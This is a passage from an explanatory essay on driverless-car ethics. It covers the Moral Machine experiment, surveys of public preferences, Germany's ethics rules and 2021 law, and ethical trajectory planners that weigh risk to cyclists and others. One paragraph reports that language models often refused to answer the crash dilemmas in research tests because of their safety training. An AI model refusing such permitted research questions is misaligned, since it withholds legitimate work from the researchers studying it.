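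Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimized casualties, but each buyer is safer still in a car that puts her first. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, as when schools require vaccination. But most respondents disapproved of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers, and in the last survey the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that would avoid many ordinary crashes.

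This result is some evidence against premise 2 of the argument for delegation, which implies that people will accept driverless cars more readily once the cars' ethics improve. Respondents were less willing to buy a car with the programming they judged more moral. However, they weren't spending any money, and the questions drew attention to the buyer's own death more than a salesperson would. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that opinion on such a new issue might change. The incentive may also be weaker in a driverless taxi, because the passenger is paying for a ride and doesn't choose the programming.

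### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers joined others to build the Moral Machine, a website that presented crash dilemmas as a kind of game. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the user clicks on the outcome she prefers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

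*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people's answers, includes a dilemma about an unavoidable crash. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Three people die either way, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as age or who is inside the car.

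The dilemmas came in sets of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among six factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three more factors varied at random throughout: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This design let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's choices, averaged over all the others.

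Each effect is a difference in the probability of being spared. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that when people had to choose whether the car would spare younger or older characters, they chose the younger ones about three times in four (roughly 0.745 against 0.255).

Respondents most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally over those who were not. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. So the experiment's almost 40 million answers showed no strong general view on whether the car should put its passengers first, which is the central conflict in the tunnel problem.

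About 490,000 users also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the preferences. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
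- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker preference for people over pets.

Some of these differences matched differences in national institutions. People in richer countries with stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. These are correlations between countries, so they do not show what caused anyone's answer.

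Whether the differences justify selling different cars in different countries depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. *The Relativistic Car* explains that under moral relativism, the same crash behaviour could be right in one culture and wrong in another if their dominant beliefs differ. Under universalism, it is right in both or wrong in both. But the clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. Two countries that both favour sparing the young and sparing more people would usually agree on a simple case. They would be more likely to disagree when those preferences conflict, such as when the car can spare either one child or two old people.

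The experiment also has limits that its large sample does not fix. Its users chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues advise policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The scenarios assumed that every outcome was certain and that the user always knew who was a child and who was a doctor, which the researchers call technologically unrealistic. The experiment also measured opinion before driverless cars had faced such dilemmas, and people might feel differently about an identified victim.

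### Language models on the same dilemmas

More recently, researchers have given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. The largest such test is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covered 75 versions of models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, and gave each one 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas in writing. For each model, Takemoto calculated the strength of its preference on all nine factors and then the distance between those nine numbers and the human ones. The distance shrank as models grew, roughly according to

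D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters. With this formula, a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human answers, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before they answer were also closer to people, especially among the smaller ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, though nearly all of them dated from 2024 or 2025.

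Takemoto describes the trend as more reliable moral judgement and recommends larger models, or ones that reason at length, where ethical failures would be serious. Both claims go further than the measurement supports, because the score measures only how closely a model matches the average choices of Moral Machine users, including their preferences about age, gender and status. A model that gave age no weight would be at least 0.49 away from the human answers, however well it matched them on everything else, so refusing to discriminate by age counts as an error.

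*SimBench* is more explicit about measuring imitation, since it tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models in initial tests often refused to answer these dilemmas because of their safety training, which is another difficulty. A car with failed brakes cannot avoid the choice as a chatbot can, because it will hit something whatever its software does.

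### When people can choose equal treatment

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Britain and Japan, found that British respondents generally favoured saving the most lives, while Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for putting pedestrians first. The paper's possible explanations include communitarian values and news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers. Moral Machine respondents in all three clusters favoured pedestrians about equally strongly, so the Japanese result may have more to do with Japan than with the Eastern cluster as a whole.

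The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a more serious challenge in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They thought the Moral Machine had created some of the preferences it reported, because its users could not ask the car to treat people equally. In a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, they gave some participants two options, such as saving men or saving women, and gave others a third option of treating both groups' lives equally.

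When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, and the general pattern of answers matched the Moral Machine's. When people could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had made the third option more attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection with a second study, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the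 car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The team also had its own unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Setting a slider in the middle meant equal treatment. Users still favoured the young, people over animals, more lives over fewer, and pedestrians crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common choice was equal treatment. The clearest change was in social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but, when asked directly, wanted the car to treat everyone alike.

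The sliders are not neutral either, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged some people from moving it to the middle. Together, the studies show that most people do not want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status. The evidence on age is mixed and depends on how researchers ask the question.

Some of these preferences also lack support from moral theory. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* compared the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine users with several moral theories. It left out gender, fitness and status because none of the theories it used distinguishes between people on those grounds.

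### The German rules

Germany answered the question of who should decide by making public rules. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and others, chaired by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, four of which deal directly with unavoidable crashes.

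Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by restricting where the cars drive and making them drive defensively. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The commission held that such a choice depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It noted that a driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully under German law, but would not necessarily be culpable. A court can take the special circumstances of a crash into account, but a programmer has to write the instruction before knowing them.

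Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". This allowance is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting, since a car that swerves towards one person to avoid three seems to be both reducing injuries and offsetting victims. One reading is that a general policy of reducing injuries benefits everyone in advance, when nobody knows who the victims will be, while offsetting means choosing a particular person to die during the crash. This reading fits the wording, but the car might behave the same way under either description.

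The last part of Rule 9 forbids the people who create the risk from sacrificing those who are not involved. A passenger in a driverless car arguably helps to create the risk, so the car should not mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save the passenger. It is less clear how the rule applies to the tunnel problem. The child did not put the car on the road, but she ran in front of it. A car that brakes in its lane and still hits her also may not count as sacrificing her under the rule.

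In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to cover driverless cars in approved areas. The federal government presented the bill as the step from testing these cars to operating them regularly. The law requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

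The table compares the German rules with the public's preferences. The figures in the third column come from Bigman and Gray's second study, except the age figure, which comes from the first.

| Choice | Moral Machine | When people could choose equal treatment | German rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly favoured people | Not asked | People first |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly favoured more | Most common answer was to save more | Reducing injuries may be justifiable |
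| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% for equal treatment | No distinction allowed |
| Women or men | Weakly favoured women | 92.6% for ignoring gender | No distinction allowed |
| Higher or lower status | Favoured higher status | 84.7% for ignoring status | No distinction allowed |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Moderately favoured legal | 53.1% for sparing the law-abiding | No specific rule |

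The main conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers to expect a strong backlash the first time a car kills children to spare adults. They did not conclude that the law should follow public opinion. A good reason for it not to is that a rule against favoring people by age protects those whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, in this case the old.

The commission also took a position on the engineers' role. *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But programmers cannot avoid the choice by declining to program it. A car with no special instructions for dilemmas will follow its ordinary ones, which may make it brake in its lane. That default is defensible, but someone still has to justify choosing it.

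### Whether these cases matter for driving

Many philosophers think this debate is a distraction. Its dilemmas come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that programming a car differs from this in several ways. The person at the tram's switch decides alone and at once, whereas many people plan a car's behaviour long in advance. The thought experiment sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which manufacturers and lawmakers cannot do. Its outcomes are also certain, while a car has only estimates.

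The choice that minimizes deaths can depend on how likely each person is to die. Suppose a car carrying one passenger can either brake in its lane and hit three pedestrians, or swerve into a wall. If braking would kill all three pedestrians and swerving would kill the passenger, minimizing deaths means swerving. But suppose braking would slow the car enough that each pedestrian has a 10% chance of dying, while the passenger has a 40% chance of dying if the car swerves. Braking then leads to 0.3 expected deaths and swerving to 0.4, so minimizing deaths means braking.

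People's opinions may also change when outcomes are uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of how such cases shape the debate, describes research in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. The Moral Machine could not have revealed this preference because the cars in its scenarios had failed brakes.

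In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich doubted that such dilemmas would occur often, if at all. A car would rarely have enough control to choose whom to hit but too little to avoid hitting anyone. He thought philosophers should pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view or turning across oncoming traffic. These happen constantly and involve trade-offs between safety and other goods long before a crash is certain.

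Bonnefon and colleagues had already answered the point about rarity by noting that, with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will sometimes happen. Awad and colleagues added that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because drivers who die cannot report having faced one and survivors may not have noticed. Both answers are reasonable, but they show only that dilemmas will occur, not that the car will recognize one in time. The German commission acknowledged in 2017 that no technology could yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash, an ability the textbook cases assume.

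Another objection is that the law already restricts what a car may do. A manufacturer cannot program a car to kill bystanders because customers prefer it, and in Germany it cannot program a car to favor the young, as participants in the Moral Machine experiment did. The bioethicist John Harris broadened this objection in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He accused the experiment's creators of reckless assumptions about the cars, morality and the law, and denied that public agreement could license anyone to program a vehicle to kill some people rather than others. Awad and colleagues had said that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy, so Harris's point is strongest against people who use the data more confidently than they did.

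Geoff Keeling defended the use of simplified cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He accepted that they differ from real crashes, but argued that they can still help to identify and test moral principles. A philosopher can hold most features of a case constant to see what difference one of them makes, as an experimenter does. For example, if the principle that a car should always protect its passenger requires it to kill ten children to save one adult, and that seems clearly wrong, there is a reason to reject the principle before considering any probabilities, even if such a crash is unlikely.

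Keeling's reply refutes the claim that simplified cases are irrelevant, but it supports only a limited use of them. They can expose a bad principle, but an engineer cannot use them to work out the probabilities, the legal duties or the correct response to a blurred shape 40 metres ahead. His argument also does not justify deciding by survey. Testing a principle means asking whether its verdict can be defended, and the number of people who chose that verdict is at most part of the answer. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers therefore favour a hybrid method that combines the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

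### What a car maker could use

A manufacturer could conclude from this debate with some confidence that its cars should damage property or hit an animal if that is the only way to avoid injuring a person, since the public, the German commission and the 2021 law all support this. It could also aim in general to reduce the number of injuries, though this would not justify steering into a bystander whenever that would mean fewer injuries. Braking in the lane is a reasonable default when the car cannot tell which option would do less harm.

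A driverless car should also not consider personal characteristics when choosing between victims. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can do this without any concept of equality, by ignoring or failing to detect gender, age and social class. An implicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, could therefore follow this rule. The car may still need to recognize children for other purposes, such as slowing down in case they run into the road, so its designers would have to keep that information from affecting which person it hits.

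The manufacturer could not turn the Moral Machine's results into a table of weights, because the 0.49 for age is an average over many pictured crashes and does not indicate how many old people a car should kill to save one child. The surveys also do not justify a company in putting its customers first. They show that some buyers want this, which gives the company a commercial reason but does not address the pedestrians' claims.

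The tunnel problem remains open. It involves one life on each side, so counting lives does not settle it, and the 2021 law forbids favouring the child for her youth. Respondents mostly opposed sacrificing the passenger for one pedestrian, while Moral Machine participants weakly preferred sparing pedestrians. A company could reasonably program the car to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, but it would have to justify that policy to the child's family as well as to the passenger.

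## How a driverless car divides risk in ordinary traffic

A driverless car puts people at some risk on every trip, even if it never faces an unavoidable crash. When it passes a cyclist, for example, moving further from the cyclist usually means moving closer to oncoming traffic. The chance of a collision is tiny either way. But if a company's cars pass cyclists millions of times a year, leaving slightly less room will injure more cyclists, and leaving slightly more may injure more people in cars.

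In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), the transport engineer Noah Goodall asked whether an automated car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other people from an equal or greater one. Human drivers do this whenever they swerve slightly to avoid someone who steps into the road.

### How a motion planner works

The motion planner is the part of the software that chooses where the car will go over the next few seconds. A typical planner repeats four steps many times a minute:

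1. It generates possible trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every point.
2. It predicts where nearby road users will go and how likely each possibility is.
3. It scores each trajectory with a cost function, a formula that adds up the things its designers want the car to avoid, such as danger, delay and hard braking.
4. It starts to drive the cheapest trajectory, then plans again with new sensor data.

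The cost function contains several moral choices. One is how much weight to give each person's risk. If the passenger's risk counts double, the car will keep further from lorries, even when that takes it closer to cyclists. Another is which severity model to use to estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone and how much worse one injury is than another.

Designers also have to trade delay against danger, because a car that only minimized risk would hardly move. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30. At those values, saving a passenger one minute would justify adding a 1 in 42 million chance of killing someone. Such figures help officials choose between public projects but are harder to defend in a car's software, where the passenger saves the minute and a cyclist may bear the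 risk. Finally, designers can set a level of risk that the car should not exceed, however much time that would save. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) lists value-laden terms that engineers would need to define technically before a car could act on them.

### Three ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The table gives invented figures for each person's risk, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

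| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Move out to the centre line | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Swing across the line, then cut back in | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

A planner that minimizes total risk passes close to the cyclist. One that minimizes the risk to the person at greatest risk moves out to the centre line. One that must expose all three people to exactly the same risk crosses the line.

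But swinging across the line is worse for everyone, including the cyclist, whom the equality rule was presumably meant to help, than moving out to the centre line. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, making some people worse off can be good in one respect even when nobody gains, and many people find that absurd. A defender of equality can reply that it is one value among several, and that a planner should first discard any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than another.

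That reply does not settle the harder choice between the first two manoeuvres. Moving out to the centre line reduces the cyclist's risk by 2 but raises the other two people's by 1.5 each. The argument for passing close is that it causes the least harm in the long run, so people who both cycle and drive will be safer overall. That argument is less persuasive to someone who always cycles. She also gains nothing from the passenger's hurry, and the car could avoid most of the risk by waiting behind her.

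Goodall has recommended risk management, which engineers use for hazards such as nuclear power stations, and he explained how to apply it to ethics in *Risk Management* (2017), a talk at the University of Southampton. In its basic form, it multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and compares the totals. It has practical advantages over a strict list of priorities. A car that must avoid hitting other vehicles above all else might speed up for a 1% chance of escaping a collision when it could have braked and had a minor one. Risk management takes account of how likely the escape is. Investigators can also trace the calculation after a crash and adjust the numbers.

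However, minimizing total expected injury can be unfair. If a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would mean hitting the one wearing a helmet, which would penalize her for being careful. Designers can prevent this by leaving helmets out of the calculation, but they need a reason other than reducing total injury to do so.

### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put several of these rules into working software. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The planner estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. When A and B collide, the change for A is

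Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root gives their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Their relative speed is 30 km/h. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2.

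The planner converts this change into a probability of serious injury, using curves the researchers fitted to American crash records. Pedestrians and cyclists have a different curve from people inside vehicles. The model leaves out age and gender, as the German rules on unavoidable crashes require. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their measure still has a moral consequence, because it treats every injury above the threshold alike, whether the victim recovers in a few months or dies.

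Next, the planner applies a cap on risk. If overtaking would exceed the cap and the car can stay behind the cyclist, it must stay behind. If no acceptable trajectory exists, the planner ignores comfort and delay and considers only risk. The risk part of the cost function is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight and the other terms are as follows:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users, so minimizing it means minimizing total risk.
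- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, a measure of inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues base it on John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off.
- J_R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks a traffic rule. The planner multiplies each person's risk by a responsibility score between 0 and just under 1.

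The figures in the overtaking example are enough to work out the first two terms.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk (J_B) | Average difference (J_E) | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Move out to the centre line | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Swing across the line, then cut back in | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the car moves to the centre line. If equality has more than one and a half times the weight of average risk, the car crosses the line, and the levelling-down problem returns. If equality has less than a seventh of the weight of average risk, the car passes close to the cyclist. So whoever sets the weights decides which rule has more influence. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the cap to future research and social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individuals might want different ones. Letting individuals choose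 would raise the same problem as Millar's proposal for the tunnel, since the passenger would be choosing other people's risk too.

The responsibility term has two problems. First, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be escaping from an attacker, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a car has too little information to judge such things fully. Second, they say the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formula in their 2022 preprint does not guarantee this. It divides the total risk by the number of people present but does not divide the discount. With three people present, each person's risk counts for a third. If one of them has a responsibility score of a half, the discount is larger than the amount her risk adds, so these two terms together favour trajectories that endanger her more. Dividing the discount by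 the number of people as well would correct this.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and they gave the remaining principles equal weight. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk.

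Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group, the ethical planner's were much lower than the selfish one's for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and about the same for the car itself. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the greatest risks. In the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The results are therefore better evidence that the ethical planner lowers the risk it calculates than that it prevents injuries. The Technical University of Munich, where they worked, planned to try the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

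Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The principles do conflict in the overtaking example, but that alone is not a reason to reject the method, because a weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts. The method still lacks an argument for any particular set of weights.

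### Estimating risk from other people's positions

The same manoeuvre can expose two road users to very different risks, because a collision may hurt one of them more or because one may be less able to predict what the other will do. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in, its software may have calculated that the gap is safe, but the other driver does not know this.

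Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk from each road user's perspective. They write that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does not account for differences in how vulnerable road users are or in how well they can predict the car. The first criticism is unfair, because that planner's harm formula gives very different figures for a cyclist and a car, but the second is correct.

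The new planner can minimize any of three costs. The egoistic cost is the car's own risk of colliding with the others, averaged over all of them. The altruistic cost is the average of the others' risk of colliding with the car. The collective cost is the mean of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The planner weighs the chosen cost against keeping to its route and its intended speed.

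Tolksdorf and colleagues ran it in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on an American highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with three levels of uncertainty about what the car would do next. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the risk to each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%, and increased the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7%. The altruistic cost had the worst overall results, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently reducing the risk to others much further.

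At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective planner stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but waited for a larger gap when they could not. When uncertainty was low, the collective planner travelled slightly further in the merging scenarios than the egoistic planner did, so considering other people did not always slow the car down.

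These percentages measure calculated risk, and injuries may not fall by as much. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand because models of how other road users predict a car's movements are at an early stage. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, whereas a real driver who is surprised may brake or swerve dangerously. Such reactions are a large part of why predictability affects safety.

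The collective cost also adds up risks, including those an egoistic planner ignores, but it has no term for equality or for the worst-off. In the overtaking example, a planner minimizing this cost would pass close to the cyclist if its estimates matched the table's figures.

### Fairness between groups of road users

A European Commission expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, who had also worked on the Moral Machine, looked at fairness over many trips. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This would apply to each new model and software update, so a company could not offset one dangerous version with several safe ones. Less congestion or pollution would not make up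 for more injuries.

The report also proposed using the cars to correct inequalities. If cyclists suffer a large share of road deaths compared with the time they spend on the road, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that share, for example by slowing down near cyclists and giving them more room. The cars could leave less room for other road users, as long as the total harm to those users did not rise above its present level.

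That condition partly answers the levelling-down objection, because it rules out making cyclists and drivers equally safe by injuring more drivers. But it compares the risk to whole categories of road user with their risk on today's roads, where people do most of the driving. A car could meet the condition and still sometimes choose a manoeuvre that was worse for everyone than another, so a planner would need to check for that separately.

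The experts thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They suggested that its behaviour could be acceptable if it followed from the same fair distribution of risk that governed the rest of its driving. A company could then prepare for such crashes without a list of whom to hit. It would still make a moral choice when it set the risk weights, because those that determine how much room a cyclist gets would also determine what happens to her in a crash.

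Some evidence suggests that the public would accept cars that share risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car travelling between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Driving in the middle gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

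On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the driverless car themselves, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% knew that the middle was safest for them, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

This differs from the earlier surveys, in which people preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. A person may accept a slightly greater risk to benefit others but refuse certain death. Participants had nothing at stake when they moved a picture on a screen, though, and people might be less generous when buying a car. Participants gave the cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one passenger, and the difference could be due to chance, so the study offers little evidence that the public supports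 special protection for cyclists. Every collision in the study was fatal, so participants also had no reason to consider how easily a cyclist is hurt.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

All these methods depend on knowing how likely a collision is and how much harm it would do. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* questions whether a car can know what another driver will do, how many people are in the next vehicle, or how badly a crash would hurt them. It recommends assigning weights to general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, and accepting that the rules will sometimes fail.

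Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* explains the difficulty by treating driving as a planning problem called a partially observed Markov decision process. A chess program knows the exact position before each move, but a driverless car must estimate its situation from incomplete evidence as well as choose what to do. For example, there may be a pedestrian behind a parked van whom the sensors haven't detected.

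Tolksdorf and colleagues' experience supports the objection. They predicted where vehicles would go using the same neural network as Geisslinger and colleagues, and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident over the first moments. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they assumed instead that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger and colleagues' collision probabilities also accounted only for uncertainty in the network's predictions, not for errors in detecting road users or controlling the car.

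A small error in a risk estimate can change which option looks safer. In the overtaking example, passing close has a total risk of 8 and moving out has a total of 9. If the cyclist's true risk in a close pass is 7.5 rather than 6, the total for passing close rises to 9.5, and moving out has the lower total. A planner that treats its estimates as exact may therefore endanger the cyclist without reducing total risk.

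But general rules also divide risk. A car that stays in the middle of its lane still leaves the cyclist a particular gap, and someone has to decide how much weight to give "stay in the lane" against "avoid people". The objection is strongest against choosing between manoeuvres with similar estimated risks. It is much weaker against slowing down behind cyclists and leaving them a generous gap, since heavy, fast vehicles injure cyclists badly under any plausible model.

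### What is known about cars in use

Patents provide some of the public evidence about how companies weigh these risks. Krügel and Uhl describe a series of patents from Google and later Waymo, its driverless-car company. In these patents, a car compares actions by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. The calculation includes risks to other road users, such as pedestrians. How much each harm should count and who decides this remain open questions.

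Another Google patent describes a car moving away from a lorry on one side, even though this takes it closer to a small car on the other. This may reduce the total risk, but it shifts some of the risk from the lorry to people in the small car, who have not agreed to it. The patent also allows for giving vulnerable road users more room. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from the software in its cars. A planner that learns from recordings of human driving may not have a separate weight for each person's risk, though it will still divide risk in some way.

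American regulators have largely left the matter to the industry. Goodall pointed out in his 2017 talk that the 2016 federal guidelines asked developers to consider ethics, and that the 2017 version dropped the request. Outsiders who don't have the weights can still check part of the result by comparing how often the cars and human drivers injure pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants in similar conditions.

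## How safe a driverless car must be, and what its record shows

Whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average driver is the easiest to measure, because police records and mileage estimates cover everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, noted that 41% of fatal crashes in the United States involved alcohol and 10% involved distraction. Because a driverless car can't be drunk, it could be safer than the average driver and still drive worse than a sober, attentive one.

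Suppose human drivers average 10 serious crashes over some distance, and sober, attentive drivers average 5. A driverless car that averages 7 over the same distance is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. Replacing drivers at random with such cars would reduce crashes, but a passenger who gave up an attentive driver for one would be at greater risk.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter standard, the careful and competent driver. Such a driver also slows down before a danger appears. The European expert group set a different kind of test, that no category of road user should be put at greater risk. A car could halve total crashes and still fail it by hitting slightly more cyclists.

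### Models of a better driver

Crash records rarely show how attentive a driver was, so Waymo has built computer models of good drivers. One model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used reconstructions of fatal crashes to simulate how Waymo's software and NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, would have responded to another road user's dangerous behaviour. Over 16 such conflicts, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model reduced it by 84%, relative to the original fatal crashes. The software left 7% of the original risk and the model left 16%, so the risk was about 56% lower with the software than with the attentive driver, which is still a large advantage. The study is small,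 comes from Waymo's own researchers, and tests only how well the software responds to danger created by someone else.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas ReD also predicts what the person would do. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who avoids getting into danger. The research behind it appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026).

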